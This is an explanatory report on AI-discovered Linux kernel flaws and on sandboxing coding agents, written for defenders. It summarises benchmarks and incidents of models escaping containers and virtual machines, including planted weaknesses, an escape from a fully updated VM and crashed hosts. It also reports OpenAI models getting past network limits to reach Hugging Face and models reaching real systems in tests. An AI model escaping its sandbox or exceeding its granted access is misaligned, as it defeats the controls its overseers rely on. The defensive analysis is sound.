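Later figures from the research organisation RAND fitted the dense view better. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection. An exploit is a program or method that uses a flaw to do something the system should prevent. The flaws used by these exploits stayed publicly unknown for an average of 6.9 years after they were first discovered. Within a year, outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile.

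If there were only a few flaws to find, separate searchers should often find the same ones, so a low rediscovery rate suggests that there are many. The rate could also be low because few people had the skill to look, or because they looked in different places. RAND's figure leaves out any flaw that a second group found and kept secret.

AI has since shown that the limits of human skill were part of the explanation. Anthropic reports that many of the flaws found by its model Claude Mythos Preview were ten or twenty years old, and that the oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The Hacker News (2026) lists a 23-year-old OpenBSD flaw among OpenAI's discoveries. The earlier decline in reports therefore meant that people had found most of the flaws they knew how to find, not that OpenBSD's old code was nearly free of them.

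### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

The largest published search so far covers the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, 2026, describes an automated system that finds flaws, tests them and writes fixes. According to *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026), some agents chose promising parts of the code and others searched those parts for mistakes. Further agents tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine, tested whether it could give an ordinary user full control, and drafted a fix.

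Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the count at each stage.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced in a virtual machine | 1,724 |
| Working exploits that gave full control | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

The last figure is much stronger evidence than a list of suspicious code, because the agents demonstrated each flaw on a standard Linux system with its usual protections on. Researchers also reviewed the findings before sending them to the kernel's maintainers, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026).

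The search cost $1.21 million at OpenAI's prices for the model, or $1,279 for each of the 948 flaws. In July, an earlier model found 166 such flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. Hacking competitions pay between $20,000 and $70,000 for a comparable exploit, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026).

The low cost helps defenders, but it would also help an attacker with a similar model. OpenAI limits access to its most capable cybersecurity models, but other companies have capable models. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in the Linux kernel and other major open-source projects.

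By the end of OpenAI's ten-day run and analysis, the kernel's developers had merged fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws, or about 6%. Fixes for another 43 were in preparation, and people were publicly discussing 299. The developers did some of this work independently of OpenAI's reports. If the three groups don't overlap, 545 flaws had no fix merged or in preparation and no public discussion.

The 6% figure shows how many usable flaws can exist at once in a kernel that people update regularly. A user who had installed every available update that day would still have had most of the 948 flaws. The figure is weak evidence of how well the maintainers are coping, since ten days is a short time to review hundreds of fixes.

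The search also doesn't reveal the total number of flaws. According to OpenNET, the agents examined 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel's code. They had picked the code where they most expected to find flaws, so the remaining 93% probably has fewer flaws per line, though nobody knows how many fewer. Dividing 948 by 7% gives about 13,500, which is therefore not a sound estimate of the total.

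### How many flaws a smaller target leaves

Google runs a hacking competition in a hardened environment with a reduced attack surface. Only 21 of OpenAI's exploits for full control worked in that environment, about 2% of the number that worked on a standard system.

The difference supports the earlier advice to remove kernel features that an agent doesn't need. But a hardened laptop wouldn't necessarily be safe from 98% of kernel flaws, because Google's environment differs from a laptop in several ways and Google's kernel may never have contained some of the flaws. An attacker also needs only one working exploit. Participants in Google's competition had demonstrated 26 exploits for full control in all of 2026, so a single automated search nearly matched their total.

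AI bug-finding also puts software besides the kernel at risk. OpenNET reports that the agents found and exploited a flaw in QEMU, the virtual machine software that isolated the tests. According to Slashdot, OpenAI's model found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. A user who moves an agent from a container to a virtual machine relies on different software, which AI can also search for flaws.

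### Tests of escape from containers

Finding a flaw and using it to escape a sandbox are separate skills. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured models' ability to escape in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. They built 18 tasks, each with a container that had a known weakness, either a configuration mistake or an old flaw in the kernel or container software. A model succeeded if it read a file stored outside the container. The researchers put each container inside a virtual machine so that a successful escape would not reach their own computers.

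Each model had five attempts at each task and was told to escape, but not which weakness was present. Experts rated the tasks from 1 to 5 for difficulty. In the first round, the best models did well on tasks at levels 1 and 2, which a security professional could solve in under half an hour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3, and no model solved a task at level 4 or 5. Overall, these two models succeeded in about half of their attempts, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%.

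The easiest tasks are the most relevant to a personal computer because they resemble mistakes people make when setting up development tools, such as giving a container far more permissions than it needs. The models also found four ways out that the researchers had left open by accident. A user setting up a container in a hurry could easily leave similar gaps.

About two months later, the researchers tested newer models and raised the limit on each attempt from 2.5 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once, but the improvement doesn't come from better models alone, because the new models could work up to forty times as long. Mythos Preview failed 14 attempts, and in all of them the sandbox had stopped responding. On a real computer, a crash might alert the user and would stop the agent from doing more.

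These rates do not estimate how often an agent would break out of a well-kept machine. The researchers had put a weakness in every container, and nobody was monitoring the agents or trying to stop them. The chance that an agent escapes is roughly

P(escape) = P(weakness present) × P(agent tries) × P(success if it tries)

Each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. The benchmark sets the first two at nearly 1 and measures only the third, which is now high for the most capable models when they get enough attempts at the benchmark's known weaknesses. Users can no longer count on an agent lacking the skill to exploit a weakness, so most of the protection has to come from having no weaknesses it can exploit.

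Marchand and colleagues recommend careful configuration to prevent the mistakes and prompt updates to fix the known flaws. But updates can't remove every weakness. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model specialised in cybersecurity, defeated an ordinary virtual machine three times: once before updates, though that attempt crashed the host, once after updates, and once after the tester had rebuilt key parts from the newest source code.

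The same model failed to escape from Firecracker, the microVM software with few simulated devices, although it crashed the host. The tester thought it might have succeeded with more time. These results come from one tester's machine running an older release of Debian, so they don't show how often agents could escape from virtual machines in general. They do show that a persistent and capable agent can escape from a fully updated virtual machine, and that a smaller attack surface makes escape harder.

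### The case that AI is draining the supply

On an optimistic reading, these results favor defenders. Attackers can use AI to find the same flaws as defenders, but finding a flaw doesn't add one to the software, and a defender's fix removes it for everyone who installs the update. Developers can also search their code before they release it. If they fix flaws faster than they introduce them, fewer will remain, and attackers will have to spend more to find each one.

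Linux kernel developers are fixing more CVEs per release than they used to. In August, kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman published a chart of the CVEs fixed in each kernel version, and he confirmed when asked that it counts fixed flaws rather than new ones. According to *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), the average was about 500 per version from 6.9 to 6.19. The number passed 1,000 with version 7.0 and 1,500 with version 7.2.

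AI is also writing some of the fixes. OpenAI's system drafted one for each of the 948 flaws. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has said that AI-written fixes accounted for most of the progress in a recent kernel version (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*). In one part of the kernel, AI-written fixes outnumbered the bug reports.

Patch the Planet, a project that OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits, sends open-source maintainers proposed fixes along with its reports. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counted 37 merged fixes in June. The project had also filed 51 public reports, and maintainers had closed 19 of them with a fix. The totals were higher than these public counts, since many projects take security reports privately.

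The age of the flaws also offers some hope. If most serious flaws have been in the code for ten or twenty years, AI is mainly clearing a backlog, which can run out. But the search will never end if most are recent, because each new version will bring more.

### The case that AI is outrunning the updates

The case for pessimism rests on the delay between finding a flaw and protecting users from it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) states that "discovery alone does not protect users".

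People still do much of the checking of AI's findings. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a researcher who had not reported several hundred possible kernel bugs because nobody had confirmed them yet. Reporting them unchecked would have left that work to the maintainers, some of whom already call themselves "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

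Canonical is moving Ubuntu's stable updates to a two-week cycle because AI finds so many bugs, Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports. A routine fix that is ready at a random point in that cycle waits a week on average for the next release, plus however long the user takes to install it.

More fixes can make a slow updater less safe. By the formula N = λW, if the number of relevant fixes quadruples and the delay stays the same, the average number of known flaws on the machine also quadruples. At 2,000 CVEs per version, the kernel's count would be about four times its old level, though many of those flaws are minor or out of an agent's reach. The table applies the same fourfold rise to the invented example of 50 relevant fixes a year.

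| Delay before a fix is active | Known flaws open on average, 50 fixes a year | Known flaws open on average, 200 fixes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| 2 days | 0.27 | 1.1 |

To stay at 1.9 open flaws, the user with the 14-day delay would have to cut it to three and a half days.

Known flaws may also become easier to exploit, because a published fix gives an attacker's model a hint about which weakness is present. Marchand and colleagues tested a similar hint in a separate experiment by telling Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 which weakness was present. With small token budgets, the hint helped both models escape much sooner. With larger budgets, it roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5's.

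### Both can be true

The optimistic reading is mainly about unreported flaws, and the pessimistic one is about flaws that have a fix but remain on people's machines. A burst of discovery can leave fewer unreported flaws but more unpatched ones. People who restart promptly to install updates then benefit from AI's discoveries, while those who put it off become easier targets.

In the example, cutting the update delay from 14 days to 2 used to reduce the average number of open flaws by 1.6. With four times as many fixes, it reduces the average by 6.6. Installing updates quickly therefore matters more than before, whichever reading is right.

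Most of the flaws have no known victims. SecurityWeek reported in August that CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws included "more than two dozen" in the Linux kernel, out of thousands with CVEs. One likely reason is that a kernel flaw of this kind usually helps only attackers who can already run code on the machine, and they can often get what they want with stolen passwords.

The catalogue is a weak guide to the future, though, because it mostly covers years when writing a kernel exploit took an expert days or weeks. If a model can do that work for about $1,300, attackers may start to use flaws they once ignored.

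### What data would decide

OpenAI reported 24 kernel exploits in June, 166 in July and 948 in October. These figures are hard to compare, because OpenAI used a stronger model in October than in July, and the June figure may come from a narrower search. The rise is therefore only limited evidence that many flaws remain, even though developers kept fixing them between reports. A better test would be to run the same model, with the same budget, on each new version of the kernel. If it found fewer flaws each time, the supply that model can find would be shrinking, though a stronger model might still find others.

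Researchers could estimate the total by comparing two independent searches of the same code, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many they catch again:

total ≈ (A × B) / C

A and B are the numbers of flaws that the two searches find, and C is the number that both find. Suppose one search finds 300 flaws, another finds 200, and 60 of them are the same. The second search found 20% of the first one's flaws, so its 200 flaws are probably about 20% of the total, which gives an estimate of 1,000. If only 6 were the same, the estimate would be 10,000.

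The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but two similar models will tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the estimate too low. OpenAI's figures can't be used for this calculation, because some of the public discussion of the 299 flaws may have started with the company's own reports. Still, the kernel documentation warns that several people often find the same bug on the same day, which suggests that rediscovery is now much more common than RAND's figure of 5.7% a year.

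Knowing when each flaw entered the code would also help. With enough dates, researchers could compare how many serious flaws developers add each year with how many they remove. Kernel developers can often work out the date from the code's history, and they need it anyway to decide which older versions require the fix.

For users, the most useful figures would be how long fixes take to become active on personal computers and when attackers first use each flaw. If AI is reducing the number of flaws left to find, fewer attacks should begin before a fix exists, but more should begin after its release if users aren't keeping up with updates. Distributors know when they release a fix, but they generally can't see when a laptop's owner restarts the machine to make it active.

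## How limits on networks, passwords and files reduce the damage

The Trail of Bits test showed that a capable agent can escape from a fully updated virtual machine, but malicious code often doesn't need to escape. If it can read the project and contact any internet address, it can steal the source code from inside the sandbox. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, from the web host Vercel, makes this point about microVMs, which the company uses to run customers' code. Limits on network connections, credentials and files reduce what such code can take or destroy, and some still help after an escape.

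### A request through a filtering proxy

When npm requests the missing library in the earlier example, a filtering proxy can check the request before it leaves the computer. In Docker Sandboxes, according to Docker's *Architecture*, ordinary outgoing connections from the microVM pass through a proxy on the host, which compares each destination with an allowlist. If the npm registry is on the list, the proxy forwards the request and returns the reply. If the package's install script then tries to contact an unlisted address, the proxy blocks the connection. Docker's *Default security posture* adds that the sandbox looks up site names through a resolver that enforces the same rules. This matters because a lookup can itself carry data out.

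An allowlist limits where data can go, but many permitted sites accept data from anyone. GitHub, for example, can host an attacker's projects as well as the user's. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, a guide to the company's sandbox for agents, treats every permitted address as a possible way out for project files, credentials and conversations. Docker's default allowlist includes broad entries such as all of googleapis.com, which Docker says covers many services besides AI. Users can list the active rules and delete the ones they don't need.

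A proxy can stop more if it reads more of each request.

| What the proxy checks | What it can stop | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The site's name | Connections to unlisted sites | Uploads to anyone's account on a permitted site |
| The site and the program contacting it | A script using a site reserved for git | Data that git itself sends |
| The site, the type of request and the page | Uploads to a site the agent only needs to read | Small amounts of data inside permitted requests |

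An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation describes a Claude Code proxy that relies on the site name the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Because of this, Anthropic warned that allowing a site as broad as GitHub could let data out. Users who wanted stricter checks could use their own proxy instead.

NemoClaw supports all three kinds of check. Its standard rule for PyPI, the Python package registry, allows only read requests, so code in the sandbox can download packages but not publish them. A rule like that would have blocked the upload in Anthropic's test, where Claude published a malicious package. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a similar restriction for agents that run on the company's servers.

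The proxy has to decrypt the connection to see the type of request, so programs in the sandbox must accept the proxy's certificate in place of the real site's. The proxy can then read everything they send, including passwords. Cloudflare (2026) limits the danger by creating a new certificate authority for each sandbox on its servers and keeping the private key outside the sandbox.

Some programs don't work with this kind of inspection. NemoClaw's npm preset passes traffic through unread to stay compatible with version 22 of Node.js, the software that runs npm. The proxy still checks the site and the program, but it can't distinguish downloading a package from publishing one.

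Every allowlist eventually needs additions. NVIDIA's red team says an approval should never carry over to later requests, because one legitimate approval can enable later abuse. But NVIDIA's own product, NemoClaw, keeps an address approved until the user deletes and recreates the sandbox. The red team's rule is safer in theory but would add to approval fatigue. A better compromise is to approve narrow addresses permanently and broad ones for a single use. The University of Cambridge starts with a closed network and widens access for each project, using the log of blocked requests to see what the project needs.

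### Closing the local network

An allowlist that blocks every address not on it also blocks the router, the network drive and the other computers in the house. They become reachable when a user gets tired of approving sites and allows the whole internet. NemoClaw's setting for this also opens private addresses, which homes and offices use internally, on the two ports that normally carry web traffic. Many routers and printers have their settings pages on those ports.

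An older default policy in Docker Sandboxes handled this better, allowing most of the internet but blocking private addresses and services on the host itself. Docker's proxy also checked the IP address behind each domain name, so that a harmless-looking name could not lead back to the user's machine.

Anyone who gives an agent internet access should check that a separate rule still blocks private addresses. If the agent needs one local service, such as a test database, the user can allow that single address and port.

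### Keys that stay outside the sandbox

A coding agent often needs credentials, for instance to propose a change on GitHub. If the key is in a file or an environment variable inside the sandbox, every package the agent installs can read it. A credential proxy avoids this by adding the key after the request has left the sandbox. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how this works:

1. The user stores the GitHub key on the host, normally in the operating system's password store.
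2. Inside the sandbox, the agent's tools find a placeholder where the key would usually be.
3. A tool sends GitHub a request containing the placeholder.
4. The proxy on the host checks that the network rules permit the site and looks up the key that belongs to it.
5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
6. GitHub's reply returns through the proxy, and the key stays on the host.

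Malware like the tampered LiteLLM release would find only the placeholder, which an attacker couldn't use elsewhere. The user can also replace a key without changing the sandbox. In Cloudflare's version, the next request uses the new key.

The proxy protects only the keys that the user has given it. An agent can still read a password in a project file, and SideKernel, the microVM sandbox for Macs, keeps only Claude's login outside the sandbox. A website may also repeat a key in its reply, for example in an error message. Docker searches replies for some kinds of key and masks them, but warns that it can't recognise every form a returned key might take.

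### What code can do with a key it cannot read

A credential proxy can't distinguish the agent's requests from those of a malicious package in the same sandbox, so it adds the key to both. If the key allows deleting projects on GitHub, the package can delete them without reading the key.

Login keys for other computers raise the same problem. Many developers keep them in an SSH agent, a program (unrelated to AI agents) that proves the user's identity to a server without revealing the key. Docker Sandboxes connect the host's SSH agent to the sandbox by default. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, any process in the sandbox can then use the agent to authenticate or sign data. Malicious code might sign a change to a project in the user's name or, if the network rules permit the connection, log in to a server as the user. Turning the connection off is safer for developers who don't need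 it.

The remedy is to give the agent a key with very few permissions. NVIDIA's red team recommends starting the sandbox with no credentials and adding only those the task requires. An agent fixing a failing test may need to read only one project, so a key that can change every project in the account gives it far more access than it needs. By default, Docker makes a stored key available to all of the user's sandboxes, so sensitive keys are worth assigning to a single sandbox instead.

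A short lifetime limits the damage if a key does get out. If a thief takes a key at a random point in its life, on average half of its life remains:

average time left = lifetime / 2

A stolen 90-day key would work for another 45 days on average, and a one-hour key for 30 minutes. A program that copies a project within seconds of stealing the key would still have enough time. The short lifetime mainly prevents the thief from using the key again a week later or selling it to someone else. Malicious code still running in the sandbox may also be able to use each new key as it arrives.

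Fetching a key repeatedly does not make it short-lived. Docker can get a key from another program on the host and, by default, fetches it again after 55 minutes. If that program returns the same key each time, a stolen copy keeps working.

### Filters need updates too

Network filters and credential proxies are programs with flaws of their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past network limits during internal security tests and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In October, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) described a filtering flaw in Vercel's sandbox. The flaw had no fix yet, and its discoverers knew of no one who had misused it.

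Docker Sandboxes have needed fixes for both kinds of filter this year. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) records a flaw in the network filter, which Docker fixed in version 0.33.0. In November, Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* described a flaw that could let a third-party agent configuration steal the real keys the proxy was supposed to hide. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0.

The filter, like the virtualisation software, therefore needs updates within a day or two of their release. If a flaw has no fix yet, the user can shorten the allowlist, remove valuable keys from the proxy or turn off the network.

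Updating doesn't help if the agent's code escapes to the host, where it can bypass the proxy and may reach the password store. GitHub's limits on a key and the key's expiry date would still apply, because GitHub enforces them on its servers.

### Copying the project in and reviewing what comes back

An agent fixing one project doesn't need the user's home folder. Docker Sandboxes offer three options for file access. The user can share a project folder directly, so the agent edits the real files. In clone mode, the agent works on a private copy and can't change the original. Or the user can share no project folder, and the agent works only with what it creates or downloads.

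Clone mode protects the project from changes, but the agent can still read the whole original folder, including files that git ignores, where developers often keep passwords. If the project is on GitHub, a sandbox with no shared folder is more private, because the agent can download its own copy, which contains only files committed to git. The user then has to give the sandbox any local settings the tests need.

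Direct sharing is the most convenient option and the riskiest. A shared folder can contain a hard link, which is a second name for a file that also appears outside the folder. Docker warns that an agent can read and change that file through the shared folder.

When the agent works on a copy of the project, nothing changes on the host until the user brings the work back. Docker advises treating the agent's changes like a contribution from a stranger. The files to read first are those that run automatically, such as build scripts and editor settings. If the agent worked directly in the user's project folder, git hooks need a separate check because git's usual list of changes doesn't show them. In clone mode, the agent can't place hooks in the user's project, but the work brought back can still include altered tests and build scripts.

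This review has an advantage over approval prompts because the user sees the finished change instead of a long series of commands. But it can fail in the same way, since few people will read 3,000 changed lines carefully, and a harmful line may look ordinary. Smaller tasks make the review easier, and running the tests in the sandbox first lets the user see whether unfamiliar code works before running it outside the sandbox.

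### Backups and disposable environments

An agent with direct access to a folder can delete everything in it, including the hidden folder where git stores the project's history. That history can be used to undo a bad edit, but it isn't a backup if the agent can delete it too. A folder that synchronises with a cloud service isn't a backup either, because the service may copy the deletion to every other device.

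A useful backup is one the agent has no permission to change. It could be an external drive that the user disconnects after each backup, or a service that keeps old versions and doesn't let the computer erase them. The disconnected drive protects the files even if the agent's code gains full control of the host. Keeping several dated copies is important because the newest may already contain the damage. With a daily backup, the user would lose at most about a day's work, provided restoring it works, which is worth testing in advance.

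Backups can restore lost files, but they don't prevent theft. The longer a sandbox exists, the more there is in it to steal. NVIDIA's red team says sandboxes accumulate material such as downloaded packages, generated scripts, saved credentials and files from earlier projects. It suggests creating a new environment for each task or replacing the environment on a schedule, such as once a week for a virtual machine.

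Stopping a sandbox may not undo the changes made inside it. In Docker Sandboxes, installed packages and other changes survive a restart and disappear only when the user removes the sandbox. Even then, files in a directly shared folder remain on the host, as does a separate store of skills that several sandboxes can share. In NemoClaw, deleting the sandbox also clears the addresses that the user approved while using it.

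Replacing the sandbox with a new one removes malware that was confined to it. If the user suspects a theft, the first step is to cancel every key the sandbox could use, because deleting the sandbox doesn't cancel them. The user may also want to save the network log before deleting anything, since it could show where the data went.

### Separate accounts and machines

Users can further separate the agent from their own files by running it under another account or on another computer. The options differ in what they protect and which risks they move elsewhere.

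| | Second user account | Spare computer | Rented remote machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The main account's private files and saved logins | Everything stored on the main computer | The main computer and the home network |
| What it costs | No money, but some trouble sharing projects | The hardware, and a second system to update | Rent, and dependence on an internet connection |
| What stays exposed or moves elsewhere | The shared kernel and the local network | The home network and any account signed in there | The project and its keys, which go to the provider |

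A second user account is the easiest limit to set up. NVIDIA's red team recommends running the agent and everything it starts under a separate user where possible. That account should have no administrator rights and no access to the main user's files. This works well against mistakes and ordinary credential-stealing programs, which would find an almost empty home folder. It does little against kernel flaws like those OpenAI's agents found, because both accounts run on the same kernel.

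If the agent's code runs on a spare computer, even a successful attack on the kernel does not expose the main computer's files unless the attacker can cross the network between them. Many home routers offer a guest network that keeps devices apart, and the spare computer should use it. An old laptop used for this purpose may no longer receive security updates. Signing in to the usual browser profile, password manager or cloud storage on the spare computer would undo much of the separation, because the agent's code could then reach those accounts.

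Running an agent on a rented machine keeps untrusted code off the user's own computer. OpenAI runs the cloud version of Codex in containers that it manages. During setup, the container can use the network to install packages and can read any secrets the user has configured. Before the agent starts, OpenAI removes the secrets and, by default, turns off network access. An agent that follows a prompt injection then has little to steal and no obvious way to send it out. Code that runs during setup may still have access to both the secrets and the network, so the choice of packages matters as much as it does on a home computer. With the network off, the agent also can't download a library that it finds missing partway through a task.

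The provider now has the project and must keep other customers' code from reaching it. In October 2026, Vercel confirmed a zero-day in KVM, the Linux hypervisor its sandboxes depend on, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). The researcher who found it reported gaining full control of the host from inside a virtual machine. Unlike most people at home, a large provider has staff to fix such flaws. But on an ordinary rented server, the customer usually has to update the operating system inside the virtual machine, and a server rented for one project and then forgotten can go unpatched for months.

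The finished work usually comes back to the personal computer, where it needs the same review as work from a local sandbox.

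## How to estimate the risk that remains in a given setup

A rough estimate helps a user decide whether an agent setup is safe enough and which protection to improve next. It multiplies three things:

expected loss per session = P(harmful code runs) × P(boundary fails against it) × loss

A session is one stretch of work with the agent. The boundary is everything between the agent's code and what the user wants to protect, including the sandbox, the network limits and the user's review of the finished work. The loss can be in money or in hours of repair.

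The numbers in this section are illustrative unless credited to a named source. Suppose harmful code runs in 1% of sessions, the boundary fails against it 10% of the time, and each failure costs $5,000. Each session then has a 0.1% chance of damage and an expected loss of $5.

Most protections act mainly on one of the three factors. Waiting a few days before installing new package versions makes harmful code less likely to run. A stricter sandbox or a shorter update delay (the W in N = λW) makes the boundary less likely to fail. Backups and short-lived keys reduce the loss. Halving any factor halves the result, so a user who already has a good microVM may gain more from a $60 backup drive than from a better microVM.

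A sandbox's chance of failing depends on the threat. One that stops almost every mistaken command may not stop an expert attacker, so the user should estimate the risk from each threat separately and add the results.

### A small risk, many times over

If each session carries the same risk p, and sessions are independent, the chance of at least one incident in n sessions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Illustrative risk per session | 100 sessions | 1,000 sessions | 10,000 sessions |
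|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Someone who starts four sessions every working day starts about 1,000 a year. At that rate, a risk that looks negligible on any one day can be more likely than not to cause an incident within the year.

Real sessions aren't independent, because the same machine and settings carry over from one to the next. Suppose that one user in ten has a badly configured sandbox that leads to an incident in 1% of sessions, and the other nine have no incidents. The average risk is still 0.1% per session, but only about 10% of users have an incident in 1,000 sessions. Those users would average ten incidents each if they carried on without noticing. For them, checking the configuration once would do more good than being careful in every session.

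### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of two layers gives the rate at which both fail together only if the failures are independent. In that case, two layers that each fail 10% of the time both fail 1% of the time.

Now suppose that half of each layer's 10% comes from a cause they share, such as a flaw in the one kernel that enforces both. That cause occurs 5% of the time and defeats both layers at once. In the other 95% of cases, each layer has to fail about 5.3% of the time for its total to stay at 10%. The chance that both fail is therefore

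0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

or about 5.3%, more than five times the figure for independent layers. A third layer with the same weakness would hardly help.

| Illustrative layers, each failing 10% of the time | All fail if independent | All fail if half of the 10% is a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1% | 5.3% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.0% |

On a Linux laptop, a container and a separate user account share a kernel, so one kernel flaw can defeat both. Layers can also fail together because they depend on the same person's habits. Someone who postpones restarts leaves both the kernel and the virtualisation software out of date, and someone who approves every prompt weakens both the network limit and the file limit.

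The classic evidence on shared failures is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They tested a method for making software more reliable, in which several people write the same program separately, the computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. The method is only as reliable as promised if errors in the different versions occur independently.

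Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small program that decides whether radar signals show a threat. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked program. Six versions never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. In two tests, eight versions failed together.

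The students made the same mistakes because they had found the same parts of the problem hard, not because they had copied from each other. More than one, for example, forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. One version failed 231 times because of this mistake and another 37 times, and every time the second failed, so did the first. Adding the first version as a backup for the second would not have prevented any of those 37 failures.

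Redundancy still helped a great deal. By Knight and Leveson's counts, an average version failed about 700 times in a million tests, and an average pair failed together about 13 times. If the versions had failed independently, the average would have been less than one joint failure per pair. A second layer is worth having, but multiplying the two layers' failure rates can greatly overstate its value.

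Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson disputed those criticisms in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A virtual machine and a network filter also do different jobs, so they may share fewer mistakes than 27 attempts at one program. But the experiment used random tests, whereas an attacker looks for the input that defeats both layers.

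An extra layer helps only on the route it guards, because code that gets past every layer on one route doesn't need another. Suppose that an attempt to escape the virtual machine succeeds 1% of the time, a permitted website leaks the data 5% of the time, and the user's review misses a harmful change 5% of the time. If these are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 10.7%. Making an escape a tenth as likely would lower that only to 9.8%, while halving either of the other two chances would lower it to 8.3%.

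### Why nobody knows the real failure rate

Measuring how often sandboxes fail on personal computers would require counting both sessions and failures. Companies that make agents can count many of the sessions, but they can't see most of the failures, and often the computer's owner can't either. For example, a thief who copies a key leaves the original in place. The developer hit by the tampered LiteLLM release noticed only because a bug in the malware froze the machine.

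Personal setups also vary too much for one rate to describe them all, and any rate would soon be out of date as models improve. The container tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can't provide such a rate because the researchers planted the weaknesses themselves. Marchand and colleagues also warn that a sandbox may still have a flaw even if a model fails to escape within a given budget.

Even well-funded specialists can't measure very rare failures. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that statistical methods can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They also argued that experiments can't justify assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently at such low failure rates.

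A user's own clean record is weak evidence too. Surgeons have the same problem when they have never seen a particular complication, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple rule for it. After n cases without an event, where n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is

maximum risk ≈ 3/n

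The rule works because, if the risk were 3/n, the chance of seeing n clean cases in a row would be only about 5%. After 1,000 sessions without an incident, the risk could still be as high as 0.3% per session, and at that rate the chance of an incident in the next 1,000 sessions is 95%. The true risk may be far lower, but you can't tell from the record alone. Lowering the upper limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 clean sessions, or about 30 years at four sessions per working day.

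This calculation assumes that the user notices every incident. If the user would notice only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.6%.

The record is even weaker evidence about the sandbox itself. If harmful code ran in 1% of those 1,000 sessions, the sandbox faced only about ten real tests. At the same confidence level, passing all ten would not rule out a sandbox that fails about a quarter of the time.

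### What attackers do and what models can do

There is no reliable failure rate, so the best evidence comes from known attacks and laboratory tests. In late 2026, the two seemed to conflict.

On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks on organisations. The attackers combined software designed for testing defences with cheap open models or illicitly resold access, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The NCSC concluded that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

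A week later, AISI reported a much more worrying result from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models took control of the target systems in every completed run, while an older model never succeeded (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The newer of the two, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier simulations.

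Both findings can be right, because the NCSC described what attackers had done with the tools they had, while AISI tested what the strongest models could do under favourable conditions. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no staff to respond to an attack. Its updates dated from before September 2026, one important Windows protection was off, and a router mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

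Attackers also have little reason to do original research while stolen passwords and old flaws still work. Even capable models often use simple methods. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

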